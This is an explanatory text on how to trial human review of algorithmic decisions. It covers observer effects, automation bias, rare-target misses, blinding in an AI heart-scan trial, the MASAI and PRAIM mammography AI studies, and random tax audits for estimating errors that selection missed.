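Being studied may change how people behave, but it doesn't change an algorithm's output. In a trial of human review against automated-only processing, people make decisions only in the review arm, so most of their reactions to the trial affect only that arm. Reviewers may work harder because someone is watching, pay more or less attention as a tool becomes familiar, come to rely on the algorithm, or miss more errors when errors are rare. The experiments on these reactions had no automated-only arm, so the figures below all describe people making judgements themselves.

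### Working harder when someone is watching

When people change their behaviour because they know about a study, this is often called the *Hawthorne effect*, after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose among closely supervised workers in the 1920s and 1930s. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure it, 12 of which found at least some evidence of it. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). Across the five of those that were randomized trials, it was 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which is consistent with no effect.

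The results for professionals vary a lot. Intensive care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 45% of the occasions that called for it when researchers announced that they were observing, compared with 29% when they observed secretly. Paediatricians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections in 46% of unobserved consultations and 17% of observed ones. But obstetricians who knew about a study estimated babies' weights no more accurately than before, and academic peer reviewers in a randomized trial wrote no better reviews when they knew about the trial. The studies of clinicians weren't randomized. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect.

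Being watched may change reviewers' effort more than their skill. That would fit these four results, though none of the studies tested this. Reviewing a benefit claim takes both effort and skill, so a watched reviewer may open every document and still not recognize a wrong decision.

If reviewers are more careful only while the trial is running, it will overstate the benefit of review. Team A in the earlier example caught 30% of the algorithm's errors and spoiled 0.5% of its correct outputs, for a net reduction of 0.72 errors per 100 cases. If the team catches 45% of errors because it is being watched, the measured reduction will rise to 1.32. If it also spoils 1% of correct outputs because it intervenes more, the reduction will be 0.84, and most of that increase will disappear.

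Comparisons between the laboratory and the clinic offer limited evidence of how being studied changes reviewers, because the two settings also differ in other ways. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine radiologists' performance in a laboratory experiment with their performance on the same mammograms in the clinic. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there. If being studied were all that mattered, they should have done better in the laboratory. But no patient depended on the laboratory readings, and the radiologists had computer-aided detection only in the clinic, according to *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013).

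The ten Australian readers studied by Soh and colleagues had much the same information in the tests as in the clinic, except that one test left out earlier images. Their overall scores tended to be higher in the tests, although the differences in sensitivity weren't statistically significant. Neither study isolates the effect of being watched, and their results differ in direction, so a test session isn't a reliable way for an organization to predict how well its reviewers will do in ordinary work.

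### Novelty and fatigue

The effect of being watched can fade quickly, but it can also come back. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues describe, patients rated the quality of consultations 13% higher when researchers sat in, but the ratings returned to their earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. In an intensive-care unit, hand hygiene rose from 47% to 55% in one announced period of observation and from 48% to 56% in another. Regular visits from the trial team might keep renewing the effect.

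Reviewers also change as they get used to a new tool. As in a staggered rollout, a short trial overstates the lasting value of review if their early attention fades, and understates it if they are still learning.

Suppose Team A catches 50% of errors in month 1, 40% in month 2 and 30% from month 3 onwards, and spoils 0.5% of correct outputs throughout. Review then removes a net 1.52, 1.12 and 0.72 errors per 100 cases in the first three months. The average over a three-month trial is 1.12, more than 50% higher than the 0.72 the office will get in later years.

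There is little evidence about how large these changes are. Wang and Baiocchi found that few trials of algorithm assistance have examined repeated exposure. A trial report should at least give error capture and introduced errors for each month, not just the override rate.

### Relying on the algorithm

Automation bias is a normal part of human review, so a trial ought to include it. It distorts the result only if reviewers rely on the algorithm more or less during the trial than they will later. A reviewer who is suspicious of the algorithm in her first month may catch errors that she would accept after a year, so the trial would overstate how well review will work.

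In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms each. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
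|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column effectively shows error capture. Even the very experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, much more often than a hospital would accept, and people might check a more reliable system even less.

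AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. This may help explain the drop, since even a skilled reviewer can't correct the AI's output if she barely looks.

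To measure reliance on an algorithm properly, researchers need to know what the same person would decide without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. On its own, that measure also includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

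*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 such ratings per condition, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the pattern by experience agrees with the mammography experiment. An office that staffs its trial with its best reviewers will probably overstate how well its ordinary reviewers would do.

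Relying on an algorithm may also wear down the skills people need to correct it. A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that four Polish centres began routine use of AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The analysis covers only the examinations without AI, 795 from before the change and 648 from after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

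They found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. This before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized, so other changes over those months could explain part of the drop. A study by Okumura and colleagues provides contrary evidence, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal" for this kind of software. It is still unclear whether colonoscopists lose skill.

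If reviewers lose skill when they work with AI, randomized comparisons become harder to interpret. Suppose the doctors had found adenomas in 27% of examinations with AI (an invented figure). A trial after the rollout would show a gain of 4.6 points over the 22.4% found without AI, even though the same doctors found 28.4% without help before the rollout. The skilling effect defined earlier captures this loss. In a trial against an automated-only arm, a slow loss of skill means that early results overstate the later value of human review.

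### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Searchers who rarely find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

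In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

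Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since one was real work and the other an experiment. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make the laboratory's advantage more striking. But Gur's radiologists also read a cancer-enriched set in the laboratory, and they did worse there than in the clinic. The controlled search task makes a prevalence effect quite believable, but the 18-point gap is a poor estimate of its size in practice.

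When an algorithm removes cases that are clearly negative, it raises the prevalence of cancer among those left for radiologists to read. In Spain's AITIC trial, cancers found by either pathway made up 0.8% of all examinations but 2.1% of those the software scored 8 to 10. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such a shift may change a radiologist's threshold without her noticing. Reading a set with higher prevalence could account for some of the extra cancers that AITIC's radiologists found with the software.

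Putting triaged and untriaged cases in one reading list hides this effect in a trial. Suppose each arm has 100,000 women, 800 of whom have cancer. In the triage arm, the software clears 60,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer, and people read the other 40,000 cases. Suppose also that readers can't see the software's scores, and that they miss 28% of cancers at a prevalence of 0.8%, 26% at 1.1% and 22% at 1.9%.

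| Reading list | Prevalence on the list | Cancers found without triage | Cancers found with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate list for each arm | 0.8% without triage, 1.9% with it | 576 of 800 | 601 of 770 |
| One mixed list | 1.1% | 592 of 800 | 570 of 770 |

Triage finds 25 more cancers when the lists are separate, but appears to find 22 fewer when the list is mixed and readers apply the same threshold to everyone. A mixed list would also hide any rise in false alarms among the cases that people read. Randomizing days or reviewers avoids the problem if each list contains cases from only one arm.

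For reviewers of benefit claims, the targets are the algorithm's errors. Sending them only the doubtful claims, where errors are more common, should raise the share of errors they catch, so a trial in which people review everything may understate how well they would do on doubtful claims alone. A better algorithm makes errors rarer, which should lower that share. In the earlier example, Team A still caught 30% of errors when the error rate fell from 4% to 2%, and it caught 11 more errors than it introduced per 10,000 cases. If it caught only 25% because errors were rarer, it would catch 50 and introduce 49, although its reviewers would probably also spoil fewer correct outputs.

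### Hiding the arm in a heart-scan trial

Researchers can prevent some of these reactions by not telling people which arm a case is in. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) did this with heart ultrasound scans. Cardiologists use these scans to measure the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Normally a sonographer, an ultrasound specialist, first traces the chamber's outline, and the cardiologist corrects it.

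The trial randomly assigned 3,495 scans from 2019 at a Los Angeles hospital to be outlined by AI or by a sonographer. In both arms, ten cardiologists could adjust the outlines and set the final figures, so a person reviewed every output.

To hide whether the AI or a sonographer had drawn an outline, He and colleagues made the two kinds look alike. The cardiologists saw both in their usual software, at a different time and workstation from the sonographers. The AI could trace every heartbeat, but it displayed only one because showing more would have revealed the source. The researchers also matched the two arms on the share of scans outlined from one camera angle and from two. The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 points in 16.8% of the AI arm and 27.2% of the sonographer arm (95% confidence interval for the difference 7.7 to 13.2 points).

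After each scan, the cardiologist guessed who had drawn the outline.

| Actual source | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (1,740 scans) | 557 | 427 | 756 |
| Sonographer (1,755 scans) | 418 | 573 | 764 |

*Bang's blinding index* summarizes the guesses in each arm:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{correct guesses}-\text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all cases in the arm}}$$

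It is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers usually call blinding good if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2. Here it is (557 − 427)/1,740, or 0.075, for the AI arm and (573 − 418)/1,755, or 0.088, for the sonographer arm. (The paper's text attaches these two values to the opposite arms, but the counts give this order.)

The blinding was good but not perfect. When the cardiologists made a definite guess, they were right 57% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck over 1,975 guesses. Blinding can also look good on average when one reviewer always knows. If one of ten equally busy cardiologists recognized every outline and the other nine guessed at random, the index would be 0.1, which would still count as good. Trials should therefore report guesses for each reviewer.

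The AI's advantage was largest when the cardiologists were unsure whether AI had drawn the outline, with an average change of 1.85 points for AI outlines and 3.56 for sonographers'. When they guessed AI, the changes were 3.64 and 3.82. These figures can't show whether suspicion changed anyone's decision, because the cardiologists guessed after finishing the scan. Someone who has just redrawn a bad outline has more to base a guess on, so the groups differ by more than chance.

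Blinding also didn't stop the cardiologists from *anchoring*, or staying close to the first number they saw. Their final figures differed by about 3 or 4 points on average from the starting figure, but by 6 or 7 from an earlier clinical reading of the same scan. The main outcome therefore partly measures how readily cardiologists leave a number alone. The result is more convincing because final figures in the AI arm were also closer to the earlier reading, by 0.94 points, and the outlines couldn't have influenced that reading.

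Hiding the arm from the cardiologists meant testing AI that traced only one heartbeat, although it could have traced them all. This removed most of their reaction to the label "AI", but they still knew they were in a study, so blinding did not remove any effect of being watched.

### Other safeguards

Before the trial, an organization can run the algorithm and record its output without showing it to anyone. It can then measure how often people disagree with the algorithm when the output can't influence them, and use that rate as a baseline for measuring reliance later. But it can't learn from this how people will respond once they see the output, as reviewers must.

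Evans and colleagues measured error capture directly by inserting cases with known answers. They invented names and identity numbers for the patients, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. But the method is laborious and yields little data. With 50 cancers, the margin of error on a miss rate of 30% is about 13 points either way. The radiologists also learned that a case was a test whenever they tried to file an abnormal report on it, which could remind them that someone was checking. Test cases would be even harder to hide in a benefits office, since a reviewer who phones an invented claimant will soon notice that the claim is fake.

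A *run-in period* lets reviewers use the new process for some weeks before the trial counts results. In the example with fading attention, leaving out the first two months would give the correct long-run figure of 0.72. But nobody knows beforehand how long the run-in has to be, and no practical length would cover a loss of skill that takes years.

Asking reviewers for their own opinion before they see the automated output may reduce their reliance on it. The radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial read each image before they saw the software's marks, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). But if the office wouldn't keep that step after the trial, the trial will measure a more careful kind of review than the one the office adopts.

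### Why nobody can fully hide an automated-only arm

In the trial by He and colleagues, a cardiologist finished every scan in both arms, so the researchers could hide the assignment. When one arm is automated-only, reviewers see only cases from the review arm, so they know the assignment of every case they work on. PRISM hides the assignment until after the mammogram, but the radiologist can still see whether the file contains an AI report.

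An office could blind reviewers to the trial arm by sending them every claim and choosing at random, without telling them the result, whether their decision or the algorithm's takes effect. But reviewers would know that half of their decisions have no effect, which might make them careless, and the office would sometimes have to enforce a refusal that its own reviewer had found to be wrong. Claims in the automated arm would also have to wait for review, so the trial could no longer measure the time that automation saves.

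Claimants can often work out which arm they are in too, because a decision that arrives within seconds can't have come from a person. The office could hold automated decisions back for two weeks, but that would again remove the difference in speed between the arms. The engineers who route the claims also have to know where each one goes.

The office can still hide the assignment from the staff who re-check decisions, and from the analysts until they have settled their methods. But this doesn't correct for reviewers being more careful than usual during the trial. Their extra care reduces errors in the review arm, and a blinded checker will accurately record that reduction whether or not the care lasts after the trial.

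## The MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography screening

MASAI is the largest completed randomized trial in which an algorithm reduced the amount of human reading. It enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It tested whether a screening programme could use one radiologist instead of two for most women if that radiologist had help from software. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both arms, so the trial has no automated-only arm.

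### How the two arms worked

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination and whether they could see marks on suspicious areas. The table shows what happened to the women in this arm among the first 80,000 enrolled in the trial. It leaves out 306 women whose images the program failed to score and who had ordinary double reading instead.

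| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

The radiologists could see the score in their worklist and next to the image. If the program had marked an image, they turned on the marks only after reading the image without them. The program also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as "extra high risk", and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

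Radiologists, not the program, decided whether to recall or clear each woman. A radiologist could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Radiologists could also recall a woman because she had reported a symptom such as a lump.

In the control arm, two radiologists read each examination, and the AI program did not process the images. In both arms, a second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that region, so the two readings were not fully independent. A second reader who knows a colleague's opinion may add less than an independent one, so a screening programme with independent readers might lose more by dropping one of them.

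The image archive randomly assigned each examination to the AI or control arm after the radiographer had taken the images. The woman and the radiographer didn't know the arm, but the radiologists did. Before each reading session, the radiologist rolled a die and read control images on a roll of 1 to 3 or images from the AI arm on a roll of 4 to 6. Reading one arm per session avoided mixed lists, which can hide the effect of triage on radiologists' attention.

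Hardly any examinations left their assigned pathway. In the AI arm, 368 of 53,052 women had ordinary reading, mostly because the software failed, and 30 of 52,882 women in the control arm had AI when they returned for repeat images. The researchers analysed these women in their original arms. Switching between pathways was too rare to explain why the trial met its non-inferiority margin.

### The results from 2023 and 2025

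In August 2023, Lång and colleagues published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if screening in the AI arm had found only about 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control arm, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI arm, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control arm.

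Most of this saving follows from the rule. If 7% of examinations have two readers and the rest have one, the number of readings falls by about 46%, whatever the radiologists find. Consensus meetings, which count as extra readings, were about equally common in both arms. Over the whole trial, 3.8% of examinations in the AI arm went to a meeting, compared with 3.7% in the control arm, so radiologists reading alone did not seem to lose confidence and refer more cases. Nobody measured how much time the radiologists saved.

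*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection for all the women. Gommers and colleagues reported interval cancers, the trial's primary outcome, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines the two reports, with the numbers of interval cancers calculated from the published rates.

| | AI arm | Control arm |
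|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arm found 29% more cancers than the control arm (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It recalled 83 more women and detected 76 more cancers, so it produced only seven more false alarms.

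The increase had been 20% in the first report. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives an increase of roughly 57% among the last 26,000 women, which fits this explanation. However, that figure depends on only 94 cancers in one arm and 59 in the other, so the difference between the early and late results could easily be chance.

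### Why "non-inferior" doesn't mean "12% fewer"

The AI arm had about 11 fewer interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish that the AI pathway caused the difference. If the two pathways were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. AusDoc's headline was nevertheless *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also described a 12% reduction.

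The AI arm had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval, 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues' acknowledgment that the study "was not powered to show superiority", but still presents the 12% reduction as a finding.

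MASAI only had to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, which its confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 did. But there were so few interval cancers that the confidence interval was wide, and to pass, the AI arm needed about 11% fewer of them than the control arm. It had 12% fewer. If each arm had had 93 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have failed.

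This means that a pathway exactly as good as double reading would have passed only about one time in five. The researchers had planned for at least 80% power, presumably because they expected more interval cancers or some benefit from the program. The lower power doesn't invalidate the result, because the confidence interval already allows for chance.

Some reports highlight an even larger gap in the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI arm had 43 invasive interval cancers of types that tend to have a worse prognosis, 27% fewer than the 59 in the control arm. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine.

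### Why sensitivity rose so clearly

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), even though the difference in interval cancers isn't. The researchers count a woman's cancer as missed if it appears as an interval cancer, so

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening}+\text{interval cancers}}$$

Sensitivity was 338/420 (80.5%) in the AI arm and 262/355 (73.8%) in the control arm. Sensitivity can rise because screening prevents interval cancers, or because it finds cancers that wouldn't have appeared before the next screen. If the AI arm had prevented no additional interval cancers and had 93, like the control arm, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra detected cancers.

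Random assignment should give the two arms about the same number of women with cancer, yet the AI arm has 65 more known cases. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably due to cancers in the control arm that nobody has diagnosed yet. Some of these will be found later, and finding such cancers earlier may help. Others might never cause harm, and similar cancers found in the AI arm would be *overdiagnosed*.

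### What the trial says about removing one reader

In the AI arm, most images had one reader instead of two, the radiologists saw a risk score, and some images carried marks. Because these changes were made together, the trial measures only their combined effect and can't show how much each contributed.

Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If dropping the second reader reduced detection in MASAI by that much, the AI's scores and marks must have added about 1.85 per 1,000 to produce the net gain of 1.4. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because two readers still read the images that contained most of the cancers. But a screening programme that kept both readers for every image and gave them the AI's scores and marks might find more cancers than either arm of MASAI.

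The scores may have affected radiologists' readings separately from the marks. The researchers chose to show the scores so that radiologists would know how likely cancer was before looking at the images. They hoped to use the prevalence effect to reduce false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones. MASAI had no group in which radiologists saw the marks without the scores, so it can't show whether this worked.

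Lång and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scores and marks hadn't caused harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate hadn't risen. But a radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers, which the false positive rate doesn't measure. The later data on interval cancers are more relevant, and they make a large harm of this kind unlikely.

A trial could measure the effect of each part by randomizing them separately. For example, every radiologist could use the program, and images scoring 1 to 9 could be randomly assigned to one reader or two. The difference between the two groups would be the effect of the second reader. However, radiologists found only about one cancer per 1,000 women in this score range, so detecting a 10% drop in cancers found would take around 3 million women. It would be much cheaper to have a second radiologist read a random sample of these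 images after the first has decided, and count the additional cancers she finds.

MASAI supports using a single experienced radiologist, aided by the scores and marks of the AI it tested, for images scoring 1 to 9 in a programme like Sweden's. The organisers of such a programme can be fairly confident that interval cancers won't rise by more than about 18%. The trial is not evidence that one reader is enough without the AI, or that the second reader contributed nothing.

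### Why it says nothing about removing both

A radiologist made or approved every decision in the AI arm, so the results include the radiologists' contribution, and the table of risk scores gives some idea of its size. Radiologists, one per woman, found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Screening would have missed all six if the program had cleared those images by itself.

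The radiologists also made a difference among the examinations with the highest risk scores. Among the first 80,000 women, the program flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the arm's total of 861, a 35% increase. Some of those 301 women may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

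These counts aren't a substitute for an automated-only arm. The radiologists knew which images had low scores as they read them, and might have found more cancers if they hadn't known. In Spain's AITIC study, two radiologists working without the software found about 0.55 cancers per 1,000 low-scoring examinations, compared with 0.2 for MASAI's single readers, though the women and the imaging also differed. The interval cancer rate also can't show what happens to women whose images nobody reads, because MASAI had no such women.

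### Objections and replies

The radiologists knew which arm they were reading for, and two of the researchers, Lång and Andersson, were among the 16 radiologists. They could have read more carefully in the AI arm because they were enthusiastic about the program, or because they knew that no colleague would check most of their readings. The researchers couldn't hide the arm, because seeing the scores was part of what they were testing. They withheld the first results from all the radiologists except Lång until enrolment had ended.

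The control arm's results were similar to the region's earlier results, which is some evidence that radiologists didn't neglect that arm. Before the trial, the programme found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.1% of women. In the control arm, radiologists found 5.0 per 1,000 and recalled 1.9%. This comparison can't show whether they took extra care in the AI arm.

MASAI covered only one region and one product. All the reading took place at one centre, on images from one make of machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that technical differences between systems will probably matter less than differences between radiologists. This is plausible, but MASAI could not test it.

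The program has also changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past Norwegian mammograms, found that a newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version MASAI used. Under MASAI's rule, more of those cancers would now get two readers. The researchers are storing the trial's images to run later versions on them. This will show the new scores, but not how radiologists would have responded to them.

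The 29% increase comes from one round of screening and may shrink in later rounds, because a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers the first time a programme uses it. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, raises the same concern in an interview with Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*.

The 2023 report showed 60 in situ cancers in the AI arm and 38 in the control arm. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*, Stephen Duffy of Queen Mary University of London said that some of these might be harmless. He asked for a breakdown of all the cancers by grade and biological type, since a similar mix in both arms would lessen the concern about overdiagnosis.

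Hernström and colleagues reported the grades of the in situ cancers in 2025. For the main type, each arm had three cancers of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. Intermediate-grade cancers increased from 20 in the standard screening arm to 29 in the AI-supported arm, and high-grade cancers from 20 to 32. This is good evidence that the additional in situ cancers were not mostly harmless, although the intermediate-grade ones leave some doubt.

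The answer is less complete for invasive cancers. The AI arm found 53 more of them, 33 of which were grade I, the least aggressive grade. It also found more of some dangerous types, including 16 triple-negative cancers against 6 in the control arm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may well be right, but the next screening rounds will provide better evidence. If the extra cancers were simply found earlier, more cancers should be diagnosed in the control women in those rounds, and the gap of 65 should narrow.

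### PRAIM, where radiologists chose the group

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it wasn't randomized. Two radiologists read every examination. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them submitted the report through a viewer with AI support. This viewer tagged some images as normal and showed a warning if a radiologist was about to pass an image that the software rated highly suspicious.

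Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the images with this tag in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

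An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose software that has no effect tags 10,000 cancer-free examinations as normal and leaves another 10,000, with 120 cancers among them, untagged. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged examinations and 40% of the untagged ones.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Not tagged | 4,000 | 6,000 |
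| Cancers | 48 | 72 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 4 | 9 |

The software seems to cut detection by more than half, only because the radiologists took the suspicious images elsewhere.

PRAIM's researchers learned about this habit during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated each examination's *propensity score*, $e$, the probability that it would end up in the AI group given who read it and whether it had the tag. They used *overlap weighting*, which weights each examination in the AI group by $1-e$ and each one in the control group by $e$. In the example, the tagged examinations count for 8,000 × 0.2 = 1,600 in the AI group and 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600 in the control group. The untagged ones count for 2,400 in each group. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations and the same detection rate, 7.2 per 1,000.

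In PRAIM, the adjustment widened the difference in cancer detection and turned the AI group's 16% higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, against 6.0 in the group without AI, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 38.4. After adjustment, it had 6.7 cancers detected against 5.7, an increase of 17.6%, and 37.4 recalls against 38.3.

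Weighting can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist also switched viewers because an untagged image looked difficult, the groups would still differ. The researchers tested for leftover bias by running the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference was 0.8%, close to the zero they expected, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. That range includes a bias half as large as the main result.

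The results for tagged examinations are a reason for caution. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, or they may have switched to the other viewer when a tagged image looked odd. The PRAIM researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged images, detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. That calculation removes the 20 cancers found in the AI group's tagged examinations, but it doesn't add back any that radiologists might have found without the tag.

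## Random tax audits as tests of algorithmic selection

A tax office can examine only a small share of the returns it receives. Often an algorithm selects the returns that a person will audit, which is selective referral, and the rest get automated-only processing, with no human review. Audits of the selected returns show how often those returns contain errors, but not how many errors the algorithm missed. To estimate those, the office has to audit a random sample of the unselected returns too.

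### Estimating the errors that selection missed

Suppose an office receives 1,000,000 returns. Its algorithm selects 10,000 for audit, and 6,000 of these prove wrong. The office also audits a random 2,000 of the other 990,000 returns and finds errors in 40, or 2%. If 2% of all the unselected returns are wrong, the algorithm missed

$$990{,}000\times\frac{40}{2{,}000}=19{,}800$$

errors. Chance could easily have put a few more or a few fewer bad returns in the sample. The 95% margin of error on the 2% is

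$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{2{,}000}}\approx0.61\text{ percentage points,}$$

or about 6,100 returns, so the number of missed errors is probably between 13,700 and 25,900. In total there are about 25,800 errors, of which selection caught 6,000, or 23% (19% to 30%, allowing for the margin).

An office that looked only at its ordinary audits would see a 60% hit rate, 30 times the rate among random audits, and would rightly conclude that its algorithm works well, even though 77% of the errors went undetected. With 10,000 audits, even perfect selection would have caught only 10,000 of the 25,800 errors, or 39%. A better algorithm could therefore find at most 4,000 more errors, and catching the rest would take more auditors.

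Most random audits find nothing, so it takes many of them to estimate the number of missed errors precisely. To estimate it to within 10%, the office would need about 19,000 random audits, nearly twice the size of its ordinary programme. Even if all 2,000 random audits found no errors, there could still be about 1,500 among the unselected returns.

### Weighting when some returns are likelier to be drawn

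Most offices don't sample all returns at the same rate. They audit more business owners, say, because business owners have more ways to make a mistake and the mistakes cost more. Each audited return then has to count for the number of returns it represents. If group $h$ has $N_h$ returns, and the office audits $n_h$ of them and finds $x_h$ errors, the estimated number of errors is

$$\sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h$$

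Suppose the 990,000 unselected returns come from 90,000 business owners and 900,000 wage earners, and the office audits 1,000 of each.

| Group | Returns | Audits | Errors found | Each audit represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owners | 90,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 90 returns | 10,800 |
| Wage earners | 900,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 900 returns | 9,000 |

The total is again 19,800. An analyst who forgot the weights would apply the raw error rate of 6.5% (130 errors in 2,000 audits) to all 990,000 returns and report about 64,000 missed errors, more than three times the correct total.

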